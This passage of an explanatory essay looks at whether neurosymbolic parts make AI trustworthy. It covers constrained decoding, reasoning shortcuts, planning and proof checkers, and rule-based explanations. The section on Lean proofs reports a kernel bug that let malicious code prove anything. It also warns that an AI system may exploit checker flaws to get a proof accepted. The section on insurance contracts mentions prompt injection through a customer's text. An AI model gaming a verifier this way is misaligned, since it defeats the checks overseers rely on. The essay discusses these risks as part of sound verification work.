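With 100 animals, this would take about 100 such steps instead of checking 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The shortcut works because the alternatives it adds together can never both be true, and the parts it multiplies involve different outputs. Developers build the circuit once, and each run takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But for some rules no compact circuit is known, so guaranteeing that outputs obey them may take too much computation, even though it is possible in principle.

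### Filtering tokens as a language model writes

Constrained decoding applies rules to a language model without changing its weights. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits a grammar, gives all the others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest. If the output has to be JSON, a standard format for structured data, and the model has just written an opening brace, the software might allow a quotation mark but block the word "Sure". Every completed output then has the right form. (A model that reaches its length limit can still stop halfway.)

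Checking outputs against a grammar can add little time to generation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unfiltered generation, after some preparation for each grammar.

The filter and the semantic probabilistic layer both remove forbidden options and rescale the probabilities of the rest, but they can give very different results. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A fit the grammar, while all of its continuations after B do. The valid answers starting with A have a total probability of 0.009, and those starting with B have 0.1. A layer that rescales the probabilities of whole answers would produce an answer starting with A about 8% of the time. A filter that checks one token at a time allows both letters, so 90% of the answers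 still start with A, and the model then has to continue in a way it would otherwise have done only 1% of the time.

Filtering can make the text worse. In an example from *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026), a model had to write a sentence with the word "uses" on both sides of "and". With an ordinary filter, it wrote a good sentence about an actress curling her hair, then repeated "end" dozens of times and added "and uses" just before the length limit. The paper's method, which also estimates how likely each token is to lead to a natural ending that fits the rule, produced a normal sentence. Another remedy is to train the model to follow the grammar in advance. *GrammarRL* (2026) did this with three sizes of model on three tasks and improved filtered output by 9.8 points on average.

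### Whether filtering lowers accuracy

Several studies since 2024 have found that language models reason less accurately when they have to produce structured output. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models and four formats and found that most of the loss came from the prompt, not from the filter that enforces the structure, which many researchers had blamed. Asking a model to reason and produce a valid structure in the same output made it less accurate even without the filter. Letting it reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Recent closed models lost little accuracy.

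Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that filtering cannot make the correct answer less likely if that answer fits the grammar and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. Filtering divides the answer's probability by the share of probability on allowed tokens at each step. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.6, and allowed tokens had 80% of the probability at one step and all of it at the others, filtering raises the answer's probability to 0.75.

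They also tested eleven open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion weights. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so the researchers could use a filter to require exactly four letters without knowing the answer. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer, this filter raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. When Qwen3.5-9B had to reason inside the JSON structure, its accuracy averaged 77%. Across the models, filters that excluded impossible answers helped more than filters that only enforced the format, with gains of up to 17.4%.

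Filters on the reasoning itself are riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that switching on the filter too early cut the reasoning short and lowered accuracy on school mathematics by more than 30%. When the filter came on only after the model had finished reasoning, every answer had a valid format, and the model used 5 to 20 extra tokens.

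On business data, filtering outputs seems to help most with tasks like one in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which asked small models to sort car complaints into one of 24 categories. The prompt listed the categories, but the models often named one that wasn't on the list. Filtering raised one model's quality score on this task by 0.35 and added almost no delay over the whole set of tasks.

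The whole-system reading is therefore well supported for valid format. A small piece of ordinary software guarantees that the output is in a valid format, which training alone does not, and the model needs no symbolic module inside it.

### Outputs that obey every rule and are wrong

Such guarantees leave a specification gap, the difference between the formal statement a system is guaranteed to satisfy and what people want from it. Ahmed and colleagues' experiments show that this gap can be wide. In one, a network had to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi from how they had ranked six others. With the layer, every prediction was a proper ranking, but only 20.8% were correct (random guessing would get 4.2%). In another, the network had to label genes with their functions, and any gene given a specific function also had to be given the broader one above it in a hierarchy. The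 labels always followed this rule, but on one dataset the full set of labels was correct for only 3.8% of genes.

Adding more rules excludes more wrong outputs, but seldom all of them. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a grammar to make language models describe business processes in well-formed JSON. The models could still connect steps in ways that the standard notation for such diagrams forbids. A stricter checker could catch that mistake, but not a flawless diagram of a process that the company doesn't follow. Similarly, the Warcraft rule could require a connected route but not the lowest-cost one, because the network had to work out the costs from the picture. Rules about the output alone can exclude nonsense and contradictions, but they can't guarantee that the output is true, because that also depends on the world.

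A rule can also exclude the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues restricted answers to one set of school mathematics problems to whole numbers of zero or more, which suited those problems. If someone used the same filter on a problem whose answer was 2.5, the model would have to return a wrong number, and the valid format would hide the error.

The gap remains when a language model translates a document into logic for a separate solver, because the model can mistranslate, as GPT-3 did for Cyc. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to catch such errors. The model may state only certain kinds of basic fact, so it can't write in the conclusion it is supposed to derive. It also has to read the source twice and reach the same verdict both times. In a test on contracts, the researchers added another check of the facts against the text, which removed a quarter of one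 model's remaining wrong answers but made the system decline to answer more often. Each wrong answer that was left still had a valid derivation behind it.

### A pedestrian reported as a red light

Rules refer to concepts such as "pedestrian", and a network has to learn which images each concept applies to. Labelling these concepts is expensive, so developers usually give the network only the final answers and the rules, and assume it will learn the concepts correctly.

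A network whose outputs obey a logical rule may not have learned the concepts in that rule. Suppose a rule requires a car to stop if there is a pedestrian. A network can satisfy the rule by never reporting a pedestrian, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains for rules of this form. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the real concepts.

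Marconato and colleagues' main example has a slightly stronger rule, that a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An image can show neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The right action is "go" for the first situation and "stop" for the other three. A network that mistakes one "stop" situation for another still stops, so each of the three has three possible labels that lead to the right action. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 labellings always produce the right action, and 26 of them mislabel at least one situation. More images of the same situations would not eliminate any of the 26.

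The error does no harm until someone changes the rules. Suppose the network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights, and engineers install it in an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. When somebody steps into the road during an emergency, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on, following its rules correctly. An explanation of the decision would mention a red light that wasn't there, and a formal proof that the vehicle always stops for "pedestrians" would cover only what the network labels as pedestrians, not the people in the road.

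A rule layer can guarantee how the label "pedestrian" relates to "stop", but it can't guarantee that the network applies that label to actual pedestrians. The network has to learn this from training data, as any other neural network does. This is a serious problem for the claim that built-in symbols make a system trustworthy.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

Shortcuts occur in real experiments as well as thought experiments. Marconato and colleagues describe neurosymbolic systems that chose actions with high accuracy on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images, while confusing pedestrians with red lights. Researchers can't detect this confusion from task accuracy, so they have to test the concepts separately or analyse the rules in advance.

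*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a way to check whether a set of rules allows only the intended reading of each concept, and tests it in eight domains. If the check finds other readings, an algorithm adds constraints until only the intended ones are left. The paper also proves that the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

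The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. Marconato and colleagues' review of ten remedies reports that this removed every shortcut on tasks with handwritten digits and simple shapes, as did giving the network a few labelled examples of each concept to compare new images with. On BDD-OIA, neither method removed all the shortcuts, and neither did two others that need no concept labels. Nobody had evaluated the other six on that dataset. In the worst case, people would have to label examples of every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations.

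Changing the rules or the tasks can also help. A rule that a red light and a green light never appear together makes it harder to confuse red lights with pedestrians, provided the images include pedestrians at green lights. But extra tasks can leave a shortcut in place even when they seem to remove it. Suppose a network learns to read digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Training it on the products 20 and 6 as well doesn't rule out every wrong reading, although Marconato and colleagues say it does. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right. Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, which they also suggest, does work, because the first sum fixes the 5 and the other digits follow from it.

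When developers can't remove the shortcuts, they can try to make the system show which concepts are uncertain. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems tend to assign high confidence even to concepts they have got wrong. A method called bears trains five to ten networks to solve the same task with different concepts, then averages their outputs. If some networks detect a pedestrian where others detect a red light, the average is uncertain, so a person knows not to rely on it. People can then label only the uncertain concepts, which takes less work than labelling everything.

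Large pretrained models might reduce the problem, since they were trained on millions of captioned pictures of pedestrians before anyone gives them a traffic rule. Marconato and colleagues expect some benefit, but they also cite studies in which such models failed to recognise basic visual concepts. In other work they cite, language models had to extract concepts from a problem and write a program to solve it. The models often reached the right answer using concepts that didn't match the input.

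## Language models that use code, solvers and proof checkers

When a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, both sides of the dispute cite the result as support for their view. Marcus counts ChatGPT's Code Interpreter as neurosymbolic, along with DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, because a model that calls code hands part of the work to symbolic AI. His opponents answer that a general-purpose network has learned to use ordinary software, as an accountant learns to use a spreadsheet, and needed no special architecture. Henry Kautz, who drew up the taxonomy of six types, titled a 2025 article *Tools Are All You Need* (according to the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*), a title either side could endorse.

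Calling these systems neurosymbolic, as with Claude Code, does little to show whether trustworthy AI requires neurosymbolic components. Software can help a model find an answer, and it can also give people a reason to believe the answer. Mathematics and planning are good areas for distinguishing these two uses, because a program can check a finished proof or plan exactly.

### The propose-and-check loop

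In the basic design, the model proposes an answer and a program runs or checks it. The result is added to the model's input, and the model tries again until an answer passes or it reaches a set limit. Suppose block A sits on block B, block C is beside them on the table, and the goal is to put B on C. The model proposes picking up B and putting it on C. A validator checks the plan step by step and returns an error saying that B can't be moved while A is on top of it. The model then proposes moving A to the table first, and the new plan passes.

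How much a pass is worth depends on the program.

| Program | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | The code ran as written | Whether the code answers the question |
| Test suite | The output is right in the tested cases | Every other case |
| Plan validator | Each step is legal and the plan reaches the goal | Whether the description matches the world |
| Proof checker | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem says what people meant |

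*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soundness from completeness in a loop where a model proposes answers and a checker tests them. The loop is sound if it never returns a wrong answer, which depends on the checker. It is complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists, which depends on the model, since a checker that only accepts or rejects can't supply an answer the model never proposes.

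A checker that accepts some wrong answers does the most harm when the model is weak. If a model is right 10% of the time, and a test suite passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then 100 proposals yield on average 10 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones. Nearly a third of the answers that reach the user are wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time, about one in 180 of the answers that passed the same tests would be wrong.

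### Planning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University proposed such a loop because they thought language models could not plan by themselves. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes 600 problems about stacking three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When the researchers renamed the actions and objects but kept the logic the same, GPT-4 solved 4% at best. A classical planner does equally well on both versions because its search doesn't depend on what the names mean. The group concluded that the models were recalling similar-looking plans rather than working out new ones. They also found that GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers to puzzles like map colouring, its results got worse because it rejected correct colourings.

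In the group's scheme, LLM-Modulo, a model proposes plans and outside critics test them. Some critics check hard requirements, such as whether each step is legal, and these must be programs that are guaranteed correct. Others judge style, and a language model may do that. With a standard validator called VAL as the critic, success on the block problems rose to 82% within 15 rounds, but on the disguised version it reached only about 10%. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, would solve 99.8% of problems, so the model must have kept failing on the same ones even after VAL had reported its errors. The checker made the accepted plans trustworthy, but it couldn't supply a correct plan when the model failed to propose one.

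Language models soon got better at planning. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested a preview of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, without a critic to check its plans. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. On larger problems, with six to 20 blocks, it solved only 23.6%. When the goal was impossible, o1 recognised this 27% of the time and produced a full plan that could not work 54% of the time. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

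In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* found that none of the nine models it tested planned robustly. That November, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported a quite different result in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 45 new problems in each of eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and gave the models no tools. They checked every plan with the validator VAL and gave each classical planner 30 minutes per problem. They later extended the study to newer models.

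| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner (Scorpion Maidu) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the disguised domains, for example by identifying the puzzle Sokoban from its structure. This doesn't seem to explain its score, because it lost seven problems in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it never recognised. GPT-5 also wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, far more than the number at which the models in Apple's Towers of Hanoi experiment had collapsed, although the task (running a lift) is repetitive.

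These results refute the claim that language models can't plan without outside help, and they are hard to reconcile with premise 4 of Marcus's argument, since nobody built a planner into Gemini. But Gemini still failed on nearly a third of the problems. A classical planner that fails normally returns nothing, whereas a language model may return a plan that doesn't work, so anyone who has to act on the plan still needs to check it with VAL. Gemini and the planner also did well in different domains. Gemini solved all 45 problems in one domain where the planner solved 30, and only 16 in another where the planner solved 31. Someone who ran both and kept any plan that VAL passed would solve at least 279 of the 360 problems. Running the planner as well would need very little extra computing power, because it runs on one ordinary processor, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips.

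### Olympiad problems

In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, solving four of the six problems and scoring 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. As Chiatti and colleagues point out, Lean guarantees that AlphaProof's proofs are correct, but AlphaProof can't explain why it tries one intermediate result rather than another.

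A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with 35 points. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit and without a proof checker. A finished system can therefore find proofs this difficult without formal machinery, which counts against the whole-system reading if the thesis is about ability.

Expert graders had to read the 2025 proofs before anyone could trust them, whereas the individual steps of a Lean proof need no grader. Human grading was adequate for a few pages of school-level mathematics, but it fails when a proof is too long for anyone to read or when models produce proofs faster than people can check them.

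### Fermat's Last Theorem and the "enormous theorem"

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a serious gap two months later, and Wiles published a repaired version in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, following a published simplification of Wiles's argument. The agents ran on a general-purpose research model, and people guided them only with occasional remarks about which part to do next.

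The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers including members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). It keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, so each agent can see what remains to be proved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* presents the platform as the only thing that changed. This is fair evidence that an explicit record outside the model helped it do something it had failed to do without one, though one project isn't a controlled experiment. It supports the whole-system reading on ability, which the Olympiad results had counted against, but doesn't support the built-in reading.

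The proof added little to anyone's confidence in the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a five-year project to do the same job, wrote on his blog that he was already 99.9% sure Wiles was right.

The classification of finite simple groups is a better example of what a checker can add. It lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a Lean version in 24 days. The work exposed many small slips and 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that had to be resolved. The most substantial concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*,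 say they found a problem in a published argument for it and used a different one. Experts had read the proof for decades without correcting these problems. The theorem survived the formalization, which gives mathematicians a much better reason to believe it.

People and models are also starting to use proof checkers to help find new results. Anthropic says that Claude seems to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs, much as it does with numerical simulations. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow have used Lean to confirm that they had a theorem before writing it up, and that one held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

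### What a Lean proof leaves to trust

A proof that Lean accepts is only as good as the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. The kernel is small, but it can still have bugs. In its release notes for 28 July, Lean (2026) disclosed a bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement. It worked even against the comparator, a tool designed to catch fraudulent proofs. The bug came to light when Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance, produced a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' own account, quoted by a forum user, they pushed a fix within an hour of the report (skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

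This matters more when an AI system writes the proof, because a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker. To check for this, Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof himself and had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found roughly 100 such lines, which defined a harmless convenience, and Buzzard judged cheating extremely unlikely.

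Axioms are easier to examine. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file and so assume the hard part of a theorem instead of proving it. Rute (2025) reckoned on the Lean users' forum that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

A mistake is easiest to miss in the statement of the theorem. Without the word "positive", Fermat's theorem would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If the statement instead required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would be trivially true because no such n exists, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. Familiar notation can also mislead. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The risk was small for Fermat's theorem because the statement takes one line, mathematicians have known it for centuries, and the comparator confirmed that Anthropic's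 version matched the one in Lean's main library.

### Translating contracts and policies

Few documents outside mathematics have a formal version that experts have agreed on, so a system has to translate them into logic before a solver can reason about them. Errors in this translation are one form of the specification gap. Suppose a travel insurance policy covers cancellation when a relative falls ill, and states elsewhere that cousins don't count as relatives. A customer writes that her cousin is in hospital. If the model translates this as "a relative is ill", the solver will produce a valid proof that the policy covers the claim, even though the policy excludes cousins.

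In the CPUNeSy paper of September 2026, Li and colleagues distinguish the solver's benefit from the losses caused by translation. On 240 legal questions that required two to four steps of reasoning, a language model alone got 84.6% right, and the same model with a solver got 98.8%. The improvement was greatest, from 69.2% to 99.2%, on questions where the conclusion didn't follow because one link in the chain was missing. The model alone had tended to skip over the gap, which a solver can't do. Adding the paper's safeguards, such as the double reading of each text, did not raise accuracy further.

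Those questions were well suited to translation. On real contracts and medical calculations, the comparison came out differently for the two models Li and colleagues tested, Seed and DeepSeek. In the overall accuracy columns, a question the system declined to answer counts as wrong.

| Task and model | Model alone | With solver and safeguards | Share of questions answered | Accuracy when it answered |
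|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, Seed | 79.6% | 81.4% | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | 79.9% | 70.9% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Medical calculations, Seed | 66.1% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 92.9% |
| Medical calculations, DeepSeek | 71.5% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 95.2% |

The full system was more accurate than the model alone on the questions it answered, but it may have declined the harder ones. Overall accuracy rose with Seed and fell with DeepSeek. When Li and colleagues sent the declined medical questions back to the same model, with the source material but no solver, overall accuracy rose to about 90% for both, though the extra answers came with no certificate. Three earlier systems that translate text for a solver, using the same two models, scored between 0% and 16% on the contracts, so translation can fail badly enough that adding a solver greatly lowers accuracy.

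Asking a model twice doesn't help if it misreads the text the same way both times. Li and colleagues tried five models on the 240 legal questions. The two whose misreadings tended to repeat did 7.9 points worse with the full system than with the better of two methods that used no solver.

(Some comparisons with and without tools measure something else. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* objects to scores that xAI, the model's developer, reported for two mathematics contests with Python switched on, because contestants are meant to work by hand. As with the Towers of Hanoi, this matters for judging the model's skill but not for deciding whether to rely on the whole system.)

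People can reduce translation errors by checking the translation before anyone uses it. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, had a large model translate an insurance policy into logic once, and experts could then correct the result. For each new claim, a smaller model only had to extract the facts, and a theorem prover made the decision. Without corrections, the system did about as well as leading reasoning models. With corrections, it beat a much larger model by more than ten percentage points, so most of the advantage came from people reading and repairing the rules. Repeated runs also gave identical decisions. Peer and Stabinger describe the design as immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document. That seems too strong because, although the prover doesn't follow instructions in a customer's text, a language model still reads that text and turns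 it into the facts the prover uses.

Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run chatbots on its cloud. A model translates the company's policy into logic, staff can review the translation, and a solver tests whether statements in the chatbot's answers follow from the policy. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". Its researchers have described their result as soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never approves a statement that doesn't follow from the policy. This is different from the share of the chatbot's answers that are true. Soundness is the right measure if false approvals are the main danger, but a service could score 99% while failing to confirm most of the correct statements it received, and a wrong or outdated policy would not lower the score.

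## Whether symbolic parts make a system's decisions explainable

Checks like Amazon's are meant to catch wrong answers. Many neurosymbolic researchers also want symbols because people can read, trace and correct a rule, but can't do the same with a billion weights. If people need explanations before they can trust a system, a trustworthy system seems to need symbolic steps. Tilwani and colleagues apply a version of this argument to law, where lawyers want to know whether a model found the right statutes and weighed competing doctrines properly.

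LeCun regards explainability as a "non-issue", according to the *Communications of the ACM* article *Neurosymbolic AI*. The best case for his view comes from cases like aspirin, which doctors prescribed because they could see that it relieved pain, about seventy years before anyone worked out how. Marcus, who disagrees with LeCun about most things, also puts validation ahead of explanation.

The article answers that users often expect explanations in medicine, finance, law and the military, for ethical and safety reasons. That shows people want explanations but doesn't show they need them. A better reply is that a bank can use a success rate to work out how many applicants it will wrongly refuse, but not whether a particular applicant is one of them. If she is refused, she needs to know the reason to contest the decision, even where no regulator demands an explanation.

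### Readable and faithful explanations

An explanation is readable if a person can understand it, and faithful if it reports what actually caused the decision. An explanation can easily be readable without being faithful, especially when it comes from a simpler model that imitates the one that made the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from American courts. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, so journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores. Because their formula included race, they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin says this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS never uses it.

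One test of an explanation's faithfulness is to change only the stated cause and see whether the decision changes. A record of the rules a program applied should pass this test, because it lists the steps the program actually took.

Being symbolic doesn't make something readable. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is entirely symbolic, but it is 13 million lines long, and nobody is going to read all of it.

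### A loan refused by a rule

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to read applicants' documents and a program with a short list of rules to decide on loans. One rule refuses a loan if existing debt repayments exceed 40% of monthly income. An applicant earns $3,000 a month and repays $900, which is 30%, but the network misses a page and reports her income as $2,000. The program calculates 45% and refuses the loan.

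The short trace lists an income of $2,000, repayments of $900, a ratio of 45%, a limit of 40%, and a refusal. It faithfully explains the decision given the facts the program received, but not why the network output $2,000.

This partial explanation is enough for an appeal. The applicant knows what she earns, so she can see the mistake and send a payslip. A clerk can then correct the figure and run the rules again, and neither has to know how the network went wrong. An auditor can confirm that no rule mentions ethnicity, then compare the reported incomes with the documents in a sample of files. If the network misreads 3% of them, she has a measured error rate and can check whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group, such as people with irregular pay.

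The trace is much less useful when nobody can easily check the facts. Rudin describes a medical network, studied by Zech and colleagues, that picked up the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. If a network like that supplied the facts to a rule-based diagnosis system, the trace might read "signs of pneumonia, therefore treat" when the network had partly responded to a label. A patient would have no way to notice this. The same problem occurs with reasoning shortcuts, where a network outputs "red light" because it detected a pedestrian.

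Symbolic rules make it possible to explain how a system gets from its neural network's output to a decision. The usefulness of that explanation depends on whether someone can check the output by other means.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin proposes using models that people can read from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list's true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

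Nobody wrote those rules by hand. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an additional rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS took under a minute to find it in this case.

A short model also gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype each of COMPAS's 130 factors 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge ought to consider it separately. Rudin suspects many judges don't know about this omission, but they could see it at once in a model they could read.

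Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. She says that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data already consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more from reading the models, which exposed problems in the data that they could fix.

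The COMPAS comparison does little to answer the objection, since experts designed COMPAS from surveys and it isn't a neural network. Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Rudin's broader claim about tables of data is more relevant. But she accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, and the bank in the example above starts with documents rather than tables, so something has to read them before a rule about income can apply.

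Her argument also gives limited support to the neurosymbolic thesis. It is a strong argument for using rules to make the decision when the facts are already in a table, but such a system may not need a neural network.

### Whether people decide better with rule-based explanations

A faithful explanation might still not help the person who reads it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. People were right 46% of the time working alone, 68% with recommendations from a simulated AI, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. The explanations helped, but the AI was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted every recommendation would have done just as well.

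One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so that people could apply general knowledge about them. The other showed four similar plates.

| | Ingredients (rule-based) | Similar plates (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| People right when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| People right when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the rule-based explanations more but caught fewer mistakes with them. This is worrying because a list of ingredients can expose the same kind of error as the misread income. For example, one list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets. A participant in a follow-up study said of these lists that "you can see what it's detecting but not why", yet found them more trustworthy.

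Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, used explanations closer to explicit rules. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had diabetes and received advice on their insulin dose. A typical explanation was that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. Such rules helped people identify the factor that had decided the advice, but not predict the advice in new situations. People who saw the rules nevertheless felt that they understood the system better.

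In a second experiment, the advice was wrong a third of the time. People who saw rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, even when it was wrong, and their decisions were not significantly better. The experiment had 45 people divided among three conditions, so it could have missed a modest improvement. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found a similar problem with explanations that point out the most important features of a case. These explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy, apparently because people relied on the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

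Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people accept a demanding explanation to avoid the effort of checking it. They cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make their own decision before seeing the computer's. If that is right, a bank might gain more from having its staff decide before they see the system's decision than from adding symbolic rules to the system.

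These experiments are better evidence against using rule-based explanations to help people make quick decisions than against using them in appeals, because none of the participants was an auditor looking for errors or an applicant who knew her own income.

### Readable checkpoints inside the model

The bank's rules operate outside its network. In the position paper *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (September 2026), Yang proposes putting readable steps inside the model. A model has "generative interpretability" if it exposes intermediate values, which Yang calls checkpoints, while computing an output. People must be able to understand the checkpoints without extra tools and change them, and a change must affect everything the model computes afterward.

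In Yang's example, a customer-service system has a checkpoint for the refund amount. If the system were about to refund $500 for a $50 order, a person or program could correct the amount before the system paid. Yang wants several checkpoints because with only one, it would be hard to tell which step had caused the problem.

Yang thinks only the checkpoints need to be readable, and opaque networks can still compute the values that fill them. Overlapping directions, like those that stored the Manhattan intersections, let a network hold far more concepts than its vectors have numbers. The network would lose most of that capacity if designers made the whole model readable by giving each direction a single meaning.

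This is a direct argument for the built-in reading, but the paper reports no experiments, so readers can't tell how much the checkpoints would reduce accuracy or whether they would prevent mistakes. Yang also acknowledges that no symbolic vocabulary yet covers as many subjects as a language model, and thinks Cyc's history shows that people can't write one that broad by hand.

The refund example doesn't obviously require a new kind of model either. A harness could hold any refund larger than the price of the order, much as Claude Code's harness stops forbidden commands. Checkpoints would help more with intermediate conclusions that never lead to a separate action, such as a judgement that the customer is lying. But a checkpoint has the same limit as the bank's trace. People could see and correct the $500 without knowing why the opaque network produced it.

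Some researchers have tried to make a network's computation readable. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that could vary how much it used operators with fixed, stated meanings, and 87% of its important computation went through them. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), code could rebuild a network from a 200-word description by setting the weights directly, without training. The rebuilt networks were perfect on algorithmic tasks and lost about 1.4 percentage points on language tasks. These results count against the assumption that a network's weights must be unreadable, but they don't show that the methods would work for the largest language models.

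### A language model's written reasoning

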